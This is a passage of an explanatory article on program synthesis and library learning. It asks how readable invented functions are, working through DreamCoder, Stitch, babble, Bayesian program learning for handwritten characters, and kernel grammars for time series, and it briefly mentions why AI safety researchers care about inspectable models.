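# Readability of abstractions invented by program-synthesis and library-learning systems

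## Programs as learned knowledge, and what it means to read them

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, often just a few inputs and their intended outputs. Its best-known product is probably FlashFill, which Microsoft researchers developed and Excel now includes. If someone types "J. M. Goodall" next to "Jane Morris Goodall", such a system can work out from that one example that "Richard Erskine Leakey" should become "R. E. Leakey".

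Some synthesis systems also add new functions to the language they write in. Researchers call this library learning, and the added functions abstractions or invented functions. Such a system stores what it learns as text, in function definitions and the programs that call them, whereas a neural network stores what it learns in numerical weights. Supporters hold that people can read this text. Critics reply that the invented functions have no names, call one another many layers deep, and exist because they compress code well, which does not guarantee that they match human concepts.

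### One task and its solution

Take the task of adding one to every number in a list. Two examples will do as a specification:

```
[1 2 3] → [2 3 4]
[7 0]   → [8 1]
```

Searching a full programming language for a solution would take far too long, so designers usually give the system a domain-specific language, or DSL: a small set of primitives (functions and constants available from the start) and rules for combining them. Ellis, Morales and colleagues, in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, a paper from 2018, started their system with sixteen generic primitives for handling sequences, among them `+`, `0`, `1`, `if`, `length` and `map`. Three of those are enough here:

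```
(λ (xs) (map (λ (x) (+ x 1)) xs))
```

The notation comes from Lisp, a family of programming languages in which the function comes first inside the parentheses, so `(+ x 1)` means x + 1. The Greek letter lambda (λ) makes a function, so `(λ (x) (+ x 1))` is the function that takes x and returns x + 1. A mathematician would write f(x) = x + 1, but a lambda function has no name like f unless someone gives it one.

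The primitive `map` takes two things, a function and a list, and applies the function to each item of the list. Given the second example, the program runs like this:

```
(map (λ (x) (+ x 1)) [7 0])
[(+ 7 1) (+ 0 1)]
[8 1]
```

A higher-order function, such as `map`, takes another function as an input. Such functions are a large part of what keeps these languages compact, because the same `map` can increment, double, negate or square every item in a list. `filter`, which keeps the items that pass a test, is also higher-order. The 2018 system had no `filter` among its primitives and built one, labelled `f0`. It then turned `[7 2 3]` into `[7 3]` by passing `f0` the test `(λ (x) (> x 2))`, which checks whether x is greater than 2.

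Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out in *LILO* that a task may have no solution if a key primitive is missing, and that search becomes hopeless if there are too many primitives. They describe designing a DSL as painstaking work for experts. Library learning is partly an attempt to automate that work.

### Numbered variables

Published libraries seldom print `x` and `xs`. They print `$0` and `$1`, a convention that the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn introduced in 1972. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, give the rule: `$i` stands for the variable of the i-th closest lambda around it, counting from zero. The lambda then has no need to name its variable, and the increment program becomes:

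```
(λ (map (λ (+ $0 1)) $0))
```

The two `$0`s are different things. The first sits inside the inner lambda and stands for a single number, while the second sits outside it and stands for the whole list. The opposite can happen too. Suppose the task is to add the length of the list to each of its items, so that `[7 0]` gives `[9 2]`. With names and then with numbers, a solution is:

```
(λ (xs) (map (λ (x) (+ x (length xs))) xs))
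(λ (map (λ (+ $0 (length $1))) $0))
```

Now the same list `xs` appears as `$1` in one place and as `$0` in another. This convention helps a machine find shared pieces of code, because programs that differ only in their variable names become identical text. A person has to count lambdas to work out which variable each number refers to. Moving code into or out of a lambda also requires renumbering some of its variables. Bowers and colleagues build this step into their algorithm, but a human reader has to do it by hand.

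### Why the shorter program wins

Many programs fit the two examples above. One of them simply stores the two lists with their answers and looks them up, and it is useless on any third list. A synthesis system therefore needs a way to choose among programs that all pass, and the usual one is to prefer the shortest. The idea goes back to work on descriptive complexity by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s. Library-learning papers tend to state it as a matter of probability. Given a task and a library (the primitives plus any invented functions), the system looks for the program that maximises

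```
log p(task | program) + log p(program | library)
```

The first term, the likelihood, measures how well the program accounts for the task. When the task is given as input-output examples, the probability is 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so this term rules out every program that fails and is equal for all programs that pass.

The second term, the prior, separates them. In Grand and colleagues' version, each function in the library has a probability, and a program's prior is the product of the probabilities of all the functions that occur in it. Each probability is less than one, so each additional use of a function in the program makes the prior smaller. The negative base-2 logarithm of the prior is the program's description length in bits.

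If the sixteen primitives of the 2018 system are all equally likely and variables are not counted, each primitive takes 4 bits. The increment program uses `map`, `+` and `1`, so it takes 12 bits and has a prior of 1 in 4,096. Replacing `(+ x 1)` with `(+ (+ x 0) 1)` doesn't change what the program does, but it lengthens it to 20 bits and makes it 256 times less probable under the prior. The lookup program is less probable still, since it grows with every example while the program with `map` stays the same length. Actual systems give their primitives unequal weights and count variables too, which changes the figures, but the prior still favors short programs.

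Length in this sense depends on the library. Adding a seventeenth function that increments a whole list shrinks the solution to a single call of about 4.1 bits. The new function's definition also takes up space, so adding it reduces the total length only if enough tasks use it. The best-known system that makes this trade-off is *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which alternates between solving tasks and extending its library.

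Neither term in the objective measures a reader's effort. A program can be short because it is simple, or because each of its symbols stands for a lot of other code. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, considers a kind of complexity that neither a change of language nor individual skill can remove, and links it to how interpretable a model can be. By that standard, an invented function may hide some of a program's complexity without much reducing the total. But human programmers also hide detail to make code readable, so compression cannot be inherently bad for readers.

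### Three senses of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" appears in the titles of both the DreamCoder and LILO papers, with a different meaning in each. Ellis and colleagues call DreamCoder's libraries interpretable because each layer is symbolic code defined in terms of earlier layers. Grand and colleagues found those same libraries hard to decipher without expertise in the domain and in lambda calculus, so they set out to make such libraries interpretable by giving the functions names and descriptions. The papers don't really contradict each other, because DreamCoder's claim is about the structure of the code and LILO's is mostly about names.

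Tan Zhi Xuan, a researcher in probabilistic programming, drew this distinction between structural and naming readability in a 2022 comment on the forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, adding that others had noted it before. Structural readability is how well a person can follow the parts of a program and their connections, whatever the parts are called. Naming readability is how fully and correctly the names and comments describe what the parts do. Xuan thought that most program-synthesis systems have something like structural readability, because people designed the space of programs the systems search, but that many lack naming readability.

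A third sense is predictability, which for a program is how well someone who has read it can say what it will do on new inputs. In the slides for their 2016 conference paper *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their own method picks out typical and untypical examples from a large collection of images. In their pilot study, three people each answered 21 questions by assigning a new image to one of two groups. The definition wasn't written with programs in mind, but it carries over to them easily.

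One of the LILO tasks shows how the three come apart. It asks for a program that replaces every vowel in a word with the letter s. Laid out over five lines, with good names, a solution reads:

```
(λ (word)
  (flatten
    (map (λ (letter)
           (if (match vowel letter) 's' letter))
         (split empty_string word))))
```

The last line cuts the word into letters. The middle lines go through them, put an s in place of each vowel and leave the rest alone, and `flatten` joins the result back into a word. Here is the same program in the notation of a learned library:

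```
(λ
  (flatten
    (map (λ
           (if (match fn_42 $0) 's' $0))
         (split empty_string $0))))
```

The program's structure is unchanged, so a reader who knows the primitives can still see that it splits a word into pieces, tests each piece against something, and joins the pieces again. But the reader can no longer tell what the test is for without looking up `fn_42`, whose definition is `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`. Looking it up takes a few seconds here, but would take longer if the definition used `fn_31` and `fn_17`.

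LILO's own solution is shorter than either version, because its library also contains a general replacement function, `fn_43`:

```
(λ (fn_43 $0 's' fn_42))
```

The description-length prior favours this form. It would also be the easiest to read with good names, something like "replace, in this word, with s, every vowel". Without them, a person can see little more than that a function receives three arguments. So the more structure a library puts into its functions, the more a reader depends on their names.

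For the input "Apple", someone who has read the version with good names will probably predict "sppls". Assuming that `match` is case-sensitive, as such functions normally are, the program returns "Appls", because the definition of `vowel` lists only lowercase letters. `vowel` is a reasonable name, but good names let readers skip definitions, which occasionally leads to mistakes like this one. A reader of the nameless version has to open the definition, and is therefore more likely to predict the output correctly.

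People can also predict a program's output without reading it. Most people could do so for this program after seeing twenty examples of its input and output words. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) conclude that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient, since a user may predict well without understanding how the model works inside. They add three conditions. The model should discard information that the task does not need, its variables should mean what the user means by them, and it should belong to a class of models that the user can reason about. The last two come close to naming and structural readability, though the condition on variables requires the user to share the concept itself, not just a label for it.

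Nobody can establish that a program is predictable by checking every possible input. Even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2 to the power of 100 possible values, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, so experimenters have to test a sample. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes the standard test, forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation of the model and has to predict the model's output. For a learned program, the code can serve as the explanation.

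Kim and colleagues' definition needs the word "efficiently" because a person with enough time can execute any program by hand. Without that word, all code whose inputs and primitives are known would count as predictable. The definition also leaves open whether the user may run the program on a computer, which would make the test trivial. For learned code, the interesting case is a person who reads the program, thinks for a reasonable time and then commits to an answer. Clean-looking code may not always make this possible. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, judged some machine-evolved programs to be human-readable yet largely opaque to experts.

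### The interest for AI safety

People who work on AI safety have a practical reason to care whether such programs are readable. If a capable AI system kept its model of the world as code, people might be able to inspect that code, see what the system treats as true and what it predicts its actions will do, and correct a mistake before the system acts on it. The DreamCoder paper ends with a related hope, that programs hold knowledge in a form both people and machines can understand. One commenter under the 2022 forum post argued that any structure that limits how an AI system thinks leaves less room for dangerous computations and less for people to examine. The post itself argues against this view, saying that models of this kind look readable mostly because of their human-written labels. Another commenter doubted that even the structure would stay readable in a model of the whole world,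 which might be a billion times more complicated than today's examples.

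## Bayesian program learning with parts designed by people

Some systems learn programs by combining elements of a vocabulary written entirely by people, without inventing new functions. The results are about as readable as learned programs get, so they are a useful standard for judging vocabularies that a system invents for itself. One well-known system of this kind learns to draw handwritten characters, and another learns to describe how a quantity changes over time.

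### A character as a drawing program

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced Bayesian program learning (BPL) in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). BPL represents each written character as a short program for drawing it. The researchers first asked people online to copy the characters of 50 alphabets with a mouse or trackpad. The alphabets included Greek, Korean and some invented for television shows or video games. The collection, called Omniglot, contains 1,623 characters and records the movements used to draw them as well as the finished images. The researchers trained BPL on 30 of the alphabets and tested it on characters from the other 20.

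BPL's vocabulary follows the way people write. A stroke starts when the pen goes down and ends when it comes up again. Brief pauses of the pen divide a stroke into sub-strokes, such as the two lines of an L. A relation specifies whether a stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or at a place that does not depend on the earlier strokes. BPL makes up a new character by choosing strokes, sub-strokes and relations at random, mostly favouring what was common in the training alphabets.

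```
choose the number of strokes
for each stroke:
    choose the number of sub-strokes
    for each sub-stroke:
        choose a basic pen movement, given the previous one
        choose its exact curve and its size
    choose a relation to the earlier strokes
```

The result is a character type, such as the letter A in general. The type is itself a program, and each run of it produces one drawing:

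```
for each stroke:
    find the starting point from the relation, with a small error
    vary the curve and size of each sub-stroke a little
    join the sub-strokes into a path for the pen
shift and rescale the whole drawing
put ink along the path, with some blur and stray pixels
```

The probability of a type, a drawing and an image together is a product of three factors:

```
P(type) × P(drawing | type) × P(image | drawing)
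```

The first factor is a prior over programs, which BPL estimates from the training alphabets rather than simply by counting symbols. For example, half of all strokes begin along an earlier stroke, and only 5% begin at the start of one.

In their *Supplementary Material for Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), the researchers illustrate the process with a character of two strokes. Without its curves and sizes, the program amounts to this:

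```
stroke 1: movements 17 and 17, starting independently
stroke 2: movement 42, starting along the first part of stroke 1
```

The researchers cut the recorded drawings into about 55,000 sub-strokes, and a clustering algorithm sorted these by shape into 1,250 groups. The groups have numbers instead of names, like `fn_42` in a learned library. But anyone can see what group 17 means by plotting it, and the plot will always show a short pen movement, because people decided in advance what kind of thing a number could stand for.

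### From one image to a program

In the tests, BPL receives a single image of a new character, without a recording of the pen's movements, and must infer a program that could have drawn it. It first thins the lines to one pixel and marks where they end or fork. Then it traces the lines many times, choosing randomly at each fork with a bias toward going straight, to produce up to 150 ways of drawing the character. BPL divides their strokes into sub-strokes, keeps the most probable candidates and adjusts them to fit the image more closely.

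To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL takes its five best programs for the first image. It adjusts their curves, sizes and positions to fit the second image, keeps their structure fixed, and computes the resulting probability of the second image. The score is high if at least one program accounts for both images without unusual distortion.

### How BPL compared with people

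In the one-shot classification test, 40 people each saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. They did this once for each of ten alphabets. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 3.3% for BPL, 8.0% for the best neural network at the time and 13.5% for a more ordinary one. Random guessing would give 95%. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) acknowledges that the human figure may be a little too high, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to do well.

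The researchers also ran "visual Turing tests", in which human judges tried to tell the machine's work from people's. In the basic version, nine people each drew a new example of a character after seeing one image of it, and BPL produced nine examples from the same image. A judge saw the two sets of nine and had to say which came from the machine. Other versions showed films of a person and BPL drawing the same character, or used new characters that people and BPL had made up. An accuracy of 50% means the judges could not tell the difference.

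| What the judges compared | Correct answers | Judges reliably above chance |
|---|---|---|
| New drawings of a given character | 52% | 3 of 48 |
| Films of a character being drawn | 59% | 6 of 30 |
| New characters for a given alphabet | 49% | 8 of 35 |
| New characters without a given alphabet | 51% | 2 of 25 |

For the last two tasks, BPL used an extension that stores strokes and tends to reuse them. This is library learning on a small scale, though the library contains only strokes.

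BPL's classification score is weak evidence that its programs are readable. When Lake and colleagues removed what BPL had learned about typical sub-strokes, positions and relations, its errors rose only from 3.3% to 3.5%, so a program can classify well without dividing a character the way a person would. The films are better evidence, because the judges could see the order and direction of the strokes. Judges picked out the machine 59% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers scrambled order and direction. BPL's programs therefore resemble the way people write, though not perfectly. The researchers did not test whether people could read a program and predict what it would draw.

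The hand-written vocabulary also let BPL learn from little data. After training on only five alphabets, it had an average error rate of 4.2%, whereas the best neural network in Lake and colleagues' 2019 comparison had one of 23.2%. Another network reached 1.5% with many more training characters and artificially distorted images. The researchers credited BPL's efficiency to its strong built-in assumptions about how characters are made, which they conceded were controversial.

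### Counting trends and cycles in time series

Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, applied a similar approach to time series, such as airline passenger numbers. Each of their programs describes a covariance kernel, a function that takes two points in time and returns how strongly the values at those times vary together. The kernel determines which curves a statistical model known as a Gaussian process treats as probable. If values one period apart vary together, for instance, then repeating curves are probable. The language has five basic kernels:

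| Symbol | Pattern |
|---|---|
| `LIN` | linear trend |
| `PER` | repeating cycle |
| `SE` | smooth variation |
| `C` | constant level |
| `WN` | random noise |

Programs can add two kernels, multiply them, or join them with `CP`, a change point where one pattern switches to another. A grammar gives each basic kernel a probability of 14%, addition and multiplication 13.5% each, and a change point 3%. These probabilities determine the prior probability of every program. The system then repeatedly replaces a random part of a program and keeps or rejects the change according to how well the new program fits the data. After enough steps, it samples programs roughly in proportion to their probability given the data.

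From worldwide airline passenger numbers for 1948 to 1960, the researchers sampled 60 programs in this way. One of them, in the notation used for the earlier examples and with most of its numbers left out, is:

```
(+ (× (+ WN C)
      (+ (PER 13.2 8.6)
         (+ LIN LIN)))
   WN)
```

Since multiplying by a constant only rescales a pattern, this comes to a linear trend, a cycle and some noise. Other sampled programs may differ, so Saad and colleagues did not rely on any single one. They wrote a few lines of code that go through a program and count how often a given symbol occurs. The probability that the data contain a cycle is then approximately the share of programs with at least one `PER`:

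```
P(cycle | data) ≈ (number of programs containing PER) / 60
```

All 60 programs contained noise, 95% contained a linear trend, 95% a cycle and 22% a change point. Without studying any program in detail, a reader can conclude that passenger numbers very probably followed a trend and a regular cycle, and probably had no abrupt change of pattern. Counting works here because `PER` means the same thing in every program. Counting `fn_42` across separately learned libraries would be pointless, because the label could refer to a different function in each.

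The researchers checked the method on five real series and a flat line, counting a pattern as present if more than half of the programs contained it. The answers matched the known structure in every case. This result is encouraging, but the test was small and most of the patterns were easy to see in a graph.

Counting symbols can also mislead. Noise multiplied by a cycle is still noise, so `(× (WN 1) (PER 2 3))` would count as periodic although its output never repeats. The numbers can be misread too. Saad and colleagues describe the second number after `PER` as the period, which is 8.6 in the earlier program. But their formula squares a sine wave of that period, so the result repeats every 4.3 units. A reader who trusts the label will predict the wrong cycle length, much as the reader of `vowel` mispredicted "Appls".

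*Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system that samples programs from the same kind of grammar and often runs 10 to 100 times faster. On 1,428 monthly economic series, it forecast more accurately than the statistical and neural methods in the comparison. So a readable vocabulary doesn't necessarily make predictions worse, at least where it suits the data.

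### Where the readability comes from

The learned programs are readable because people built these languages from familiar ideas, such as strokes, trends and cycles, and chose rules for combining them that preserve their meaning. Adding two kernels adds the patterns they represent, and a stroke is still a stroke in any character. Learning determines which building blocks appear and how they fit together, but it cannot change what they mean.

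Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, extended this to produce written reports. They gave each kernel an English phrase. `PER` is a "periodic function", and multiplying it by `LIN` adds "with linearly varying amplitude". Before describing a program, their system multiplies out the brackets and simplifies the result, so it can describe each term of the sum separately. For the airline data, it reported a linear increase, a yearly cycle of growing size, a smooth variation, and noise that also grew.

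Familiar ideas were not enough by themselves, however. Lloyd and colleagues dropped one standard kernel because it mixed long-term trends with short-term variation in a single component, which was hard to describe simply. They also redefined `PER` and `LIN`, whose earlier versions each contained a hidden constant. With the constants left in, the product of a cycle and a trend expands to four terms:

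```
(PER + C) × (LIN + C) = PER × LIN + PER + LIN + C
```

After the change, the same product is a single term with a single description. The language can still express much the same range of models, and its predictive accuracy is also much the same. The researchers also made a version of the search that favours programs with fewer terms. On 13 series, it extrapolated somewhat less accurately overall than the unrestricted version, though both generally did better than the other methods.

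### What the designers left out

A fixed vocabulary limits what a system can learn. Lake and colleagues list several things that people see in characters but BPL cannot express, including parallel lines, symmetry, and optional parts such as the bar that some people put through a 7. Its relations also specify only where a stroke begins. In a three-stroke triangle, the second stroke can begin at the end of the first and the third at the end of the second, but no relation can require the third to end where the first began. The program may draw a closed triangle, but nothing in its code tells a reader that the triangle should be closed.

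BPL chooses the shape of each stroke without regard to the others, so the strokes of a made-up character can overlap in ways that look unnatural. For the tasks with new characters, the researchers measured overlap in real characters and adjusted BPL's output to match, rather than adding a rule about overlap to the language. The correction improves the characters, but someone who reads only the program for a character will not learn of it.

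In time series, a gap in the vocabulary can be harder to notice. Lloyd and colleagues' language does not cover autoregressive models, which calculate each value from the ones before it, and they left a language for such models to future research. Saad and colleagues' 2019 system uses the same five basic kernels. Given data from an autoregressive process, it can only return the best available mixture of trends, cycles, smooth variation and noise. That description will be as easy to read as a correct one, so poor predictions may be the only sign of the problem. On a series of solar measurements, Saad and colleagues' forecasts had errors 47% larger than those of a standard autoregressive method, though one series does not prove that the vocabulary was at fault.

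When the language lacks a concept, a person has to notice and add it, as Lloyd and colleagues did with change points, which an earlier version of their language lacked. This is feasible for pen strokes and economic data, where people already know most of the relevant ideas, but some critics doubt that it could ever extend to a model of the whole world. Systems that invent functions can add to the vocabulary on their own, but nobody has decided beforehand what the new symbols mean.

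## How a wake-sleep system invents functions

DreamCoder starts with a set of primitives and a collection of tasks, typically 100 to 200. It ends with a library of invented functions and a neural network that predicts which functions a new task will need. It builds both by repeating three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks. In the abstraction phase, it looks for structure that those programs share and adds it to the library as new functions. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network. The names come from the wake-sleep algorithm, a method for training neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and others published in 1995. A full run usually takes about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

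### The three updates

In their 2020 paper, Ellis and colleagues write the cycle as three updates:

```
Wake:         ρx = argmax  P[x|ρ] P[ρ|L]
              over programs ρ for which Q(ρ|x) is large

Abstraction:  L = argmax  P[L] ∏ max P[x|ρ] P[ρ|L]
              ∏ over all tasks x in X
              max over all refactorings ρ of ρx

Dreaming:     train Q(ρ|x) to approximate P[ρ|x,L]
              on tasks x from X (replays) or from L (fantasies)
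```

Here X is the collection of tasks, x is one task, ρ (rho) is a program, ρx is the best program found for task x, and L is the library. The likelihood, P[x|ρ], rules out programs that get an example wrong, and the prior, P[ρ|L], favours programs that are short in the current library. P[L] is a prior over libraries and is larger when their definitions are shorter. P[ρ|x,L] is the probability of a program given both the task and the library, and is proportional to P[x|ρ] times P[ρ|L]. Q(ρ|x) is the network's quick estimate of that probability. "Argmax" means the choice that maximises the expression after it, and ∏ means multiplying over all the tasks.

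In the wake phase, DreamCoder goes through programs in order, from the most to the least probable according to Q, and runs each one on the examples until time runs out. It keeps up to five of the best solutions for each task. One task turns `[7 2 3]` into `[4 3 8]` and `[3 8]` into `[9 4]`. With two invented functions in the library, the solution is short:

```
(map f1 (fold f2 nil x))

f1(x) = (+ x 1)
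f2(z) = (fold cons (cons z nil))
```

The primitive `fold` goes through a list and builds a result one item at a time. `cons` puts an item at the front of a list, and `nil` is the empty list. The function `f2` puts an item at the end of a list, so folding it through x reverses x. Then `map` adds one to every item. Most readers will recognise `f1` at once but will need to work out `f2`, which is only a few symbols longer.

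Ellis and colleagues note that search effort is roughly b to the power of d, where d is the length of the program and b is the number of plausible functions at each step. With 20 plausible functions and a program of six symbols, there are 64 million possible programs. If a new function shortens the solution to three symbols, there are 21 options at each step but only 9,261 programs. If the network then narrows the options to five, 125 programs remain. The library reduces d but increases b, and the network then reduces b. The system keeps invented functions because they make this search feasible, so any readability they have is a by-product.

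A couple of hundred tasks are too few to train a neural network, so DreamCoder creates more in its dreaming phase. It builds random programs from the library, runs them, and treats the results as new tasks, called fantasies. It then looks for the most probable program that solves each fantasy and trains the network to predict that program. The network also trains on replays, which are real tasks paired with the solutions DreamCoder found for them. As the library grows, the fantasies become more varied and more like the real tasks.

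For each task, the network assigns every function a probability that depends on which function would call it and in which argument position. It can learn, for instance, that zero is a poor argument for `+`. Ellis and colleagues tested this in the 2021 version of their paper with a language that had little more than addition, 0 and 1. About 2.5% of the programs they sampled from DreamCoder's network added zero, compared with 37.4% for a network trained in an older way. So the network tends to settle on one of many equivalent ways of writing a program, which also means less pointless code for the reader.

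The system needs both its network and its growing library. In drawing and tower building, versions missing one of them never solved more than 60% of new tasks, while the full system solved nearly all of them.

### Inventing map

The abstraction phase is where new functions come from. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues withheld `map`, `fold` and every other function that works through a list. They left only basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, plus a primitive called `Y` that lets a function call itself. Two of the tasks were to double each number in a list and to subtract one from each number. Here are the programs that DreamCoder found, with readable variable names:

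```
(Y (λ (self xs)
     (if (nil? xs) nil
         (cons (+ (car xs) (car xs))
               (self (cdr xs))))))

(Y (λ (self xs)
     (if (nil? xs) nil
         (cons (- (car xs) 1)
               (self (cdr xs))))))
```

In both programs, `xs` is the list and `self` is the program itself. The primitive `car` returns the first item of a list and `cdr` returns the rest. The first program returns the empty list if `xs` is empty. Otherwise, it returns twice the first item, followed by the result of running itself on the rest.

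A programmer would notice that the two differ only in the third line. But DreamCoder cannot simply cut out `(+ (car xs) (car xs))` and pass it in as an argument, because `xs` means nothing outside the program. It has to rewrite the expression first, as a function applied to the first item:

```
((λ (z) (+ z z)) (car xs))
```

The part that doubles a number no longer mentions `xs`, so DreamCoder can move it outside and call it `f`:

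```
((λ (f)
   (Y (λ (self xs)
        (if (nil? xs) nil
            (cons (f (car xs))
                  (self (cdr xs)))))))
 (λ (z) (+ z z)))
```

The same steps turn the second program into an identical block of code followed by `(λ (z) (- z 1))`. The shared block becomes a new function, and the two solutions shrink to this:

```
(map (λ (z) (+ z z)))
(map (λ (z) (- z 1)))
```

The researchers recognised the function as one familiar to Lisp programmers and called it `map`. DreamCoder identifies it only by its definition. Excluding lambdas and brackets, the two original programs have 14 and 13 symbols. The definition of `map` has 12 and each new program has 4, so the total falls from 27 to 20.

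Finding this rewrite among all the others is hard. Running a program replaces variables by their values, and DreamCoder applies that rule in reverse, turning values back into variables. It can do so in a huge number of ways. Even `(+ 5 5)` has four rewrites that take out the number 5:

```
((λ (x) (+ 5 5)) 5)
((λ (x) (+ 5 x)) 5)
((λ (x) (+ x 5)) 5)
((λ (x) (+ x x)) 5)
```

The last one contains a function that doubles a number, which is probably what a person would choose. The first contains a function that ignores its input. For the two list programs, there are about 10^14 refactorings, and listing them all would take centuries. DreamCoder stores them in a version space, a data structure that writes the common parts once and marks the places where the programs differ:

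```
((λ (x) (+ {5 or x} {5 or x})) 5)
```

This single expression stands for all four rewrites. An expression with thirty independent choices of this kind would stand for about a billion programs. Similarly, a version space of about a million nodes holds all 10^14 refactorings, and DreamCoder can build it in minutes. The version space also records which expressions are equivalent, so DreamCoder can combine small rewrites. If it has found that `(+ 1 1)` is `(double 1)` and that `(+ 5 5)` is `(double 5)`, it can use both in one larger program without searching for the combination. The version space grows exponentially with the number of reversed steps, so that number still has to be limited, normally to three.

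The version space contains both sensible and silly functions. To choose among them, DreamCoder finds the shortest form each program could take if a given candidate were in the library. It adds the candidate that most improves the total score, and repeats this until no candidate improves it.

### When a new function pays for itself

Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *babble*, give a simple formula for what a new function saves. It counts nodes in the tree structure of a program, which are roughly its symbols. If a function's definition has s nodes and v arguments, each occurring once in the definition, then using the function n times changes the total size by

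```
s + n × (1 + v - s)
```

The library has to store the definition once, which costs s nodes. Each use then replaces s nodes by one node for the call and one for each argument (longer arguments cost the same before and after). For a fragment of ten nodes without arguments, the figures are:

| Uses | Nodes before | Definition | Calls | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
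| 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Two uses of a ten-node fragment are therefore enough to create a function, whether or not a person would recognise a concept in it. Smaller functions need more uses, even when they are easy to understand. `(+ x 1)`, or "add one", has three nodes and one argument, so it saves nothing until its fourth use, when 12 nodes become 11.

DreamCoder's own score is more complicated because it uses probabilities. A setting determines the penalty for each symbol in a definition, and each additional function adds a fixed penalty. According to Bowers and colleagues, DreamCoder also discards functions that are useful for only one task, so the two uses have to come from different tasks. These details can raise the number of uses a function needs, but they don't change what the score measures.

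The abstraction phase's objective combines the likelihood, the prior over programs, and a prior over libraries that rewards only short definitions. None of these terms rewards readability, so the score does not depend on whether a function matches a familiar idea or on how many other definitions a reader must look up to understand it.

Even so, some of the invented functions are easy to recognise. DreamCoder invented functions for polygons, circles, spirals and repeating any drawing around a centre in the drawing tasks, and for arches, staircases and bridges in the tower-building tasks. Ellis and colleagues also found drawing functions that they labelled "s-curve" and "arc" and described as perhaps less interpretable, though useful for many tasks. The recognisable functions resemble the objects in the training tasks. If people supply tasks full of polygons, code for polygons will recur, and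 compression will turn it into a function. This is a good reason to expect readable functions in domains that people have already organised, but less reason to expect them elsewhere.

### Matching code as it stands

DreamCoder's rewriting is thorough but slow. Stitch, the system that Bowers and colleagues built, leaves the programs as they are and searches directly for the function that saves the most. Their paper illustrates this with three short programs:

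```
(λ (x) (+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)))
(λ (xs) (map (λ (x) (+ 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x)))) xs))
(λ (x) (* 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))))
```

Stitch starts with an empty template, written `??`, and fills it in from the top down. The template `(+ 3 ??)` matches four places in these programs. The more specific `(+ 3 (* ?? ??))` matches only three, because it no longer fits `(+ 3 x)`. Adding detail to a template can never produce new matches, so the total size of the code that a template matches is an upper limit on what any function developed from it could save. If that limit is below the saving of the best function so far, Stitch drops the template and everything that could grow out of it. For these programs, the search ends with

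```
fn0 = (λ (a b) (+ 3 (* a b)))
```

This function multiplies two numbers and adds three. By the formula above, it saves exactly one node. The programs are artificial, but they show that Stitch can find the best possible function for a set of programs and still produce one that hardly anyone would have a concept for.

Bowers and colleagues report that Stitch is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and uses about a hundredth of the memory. On DreamCoder's own tasks, it usually compresses the programs at least as well. They also tested both systems on eight larger collections, each with 250 programs that draw objects such as furniture or build structures such as castles. Stitch took between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds per collection, while DreamCoder found no functions in any of them, even with several hours and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch finds one function at a time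 and rewrites all the programs with it before looking for the next, so later functions can call earlier ones.

Stitch is fast, but it matches code only as written, so it cannot by itself turn `(+ (car xs) (car xs))` into a function applied to `(car xs)`, the step that exposed `map`. Bowers and colleagues tested whether a version of Stitch would find five standard higher-order functions in programs from DreamCoder's Lisp experiment. The basic version found `map` and two others but missed `filter` and `unfold`. When they combined it with one step of DreamCoder's rewriting and with DreamCoder's scoring, it found all five in under an hour. DreamCoder needed four rewriting steps and more than two and a half days to do the same.

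A function like `map` separates how a program goes through a list from what it does to each item, which makes both parts easier to understand. A system that only matches existing code will find fewer such functions and more templates like `fn0`. However, Stitch's search can use any measure of a function's usefulness, not just compression, although it is fast only if there is a way to calculate an upper limit on that measure for a partly filled template.

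### Matching code that means the same

The babble system, by Cao and colleagues, can find a function shared by expressions that are written differently. Both `(+ 2 1)` and `(+ 1 3)` add one to a number, but a program that compares only their text will miss this. If a person gives babble the rule that X + Y equals Y + X, it can treat the second expression as `(+ 3 1)` and find the shared function. It stores all the equivalent forms in an e-graph (equivalence graph), which groups expressions that mean the same.

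To find candidates, babble uses anti-unification, a technique from around 1970 that computes the most specific pattern covering two expressions. It compares them from the top, keeps whatever agrees, and puts a variable wherever they differ. If the same difference occurs again, it uses the same variable again. Here are a hexagon and an octagon in a simplified drawing language, with their common pattern below:

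```
scale(repRot(side(6), 6, 2π/6), 1)
scale(repRot(side(8), 8, 2π/8), 2)

scale(repRot(side(X), X, 2π/X), Y)
```

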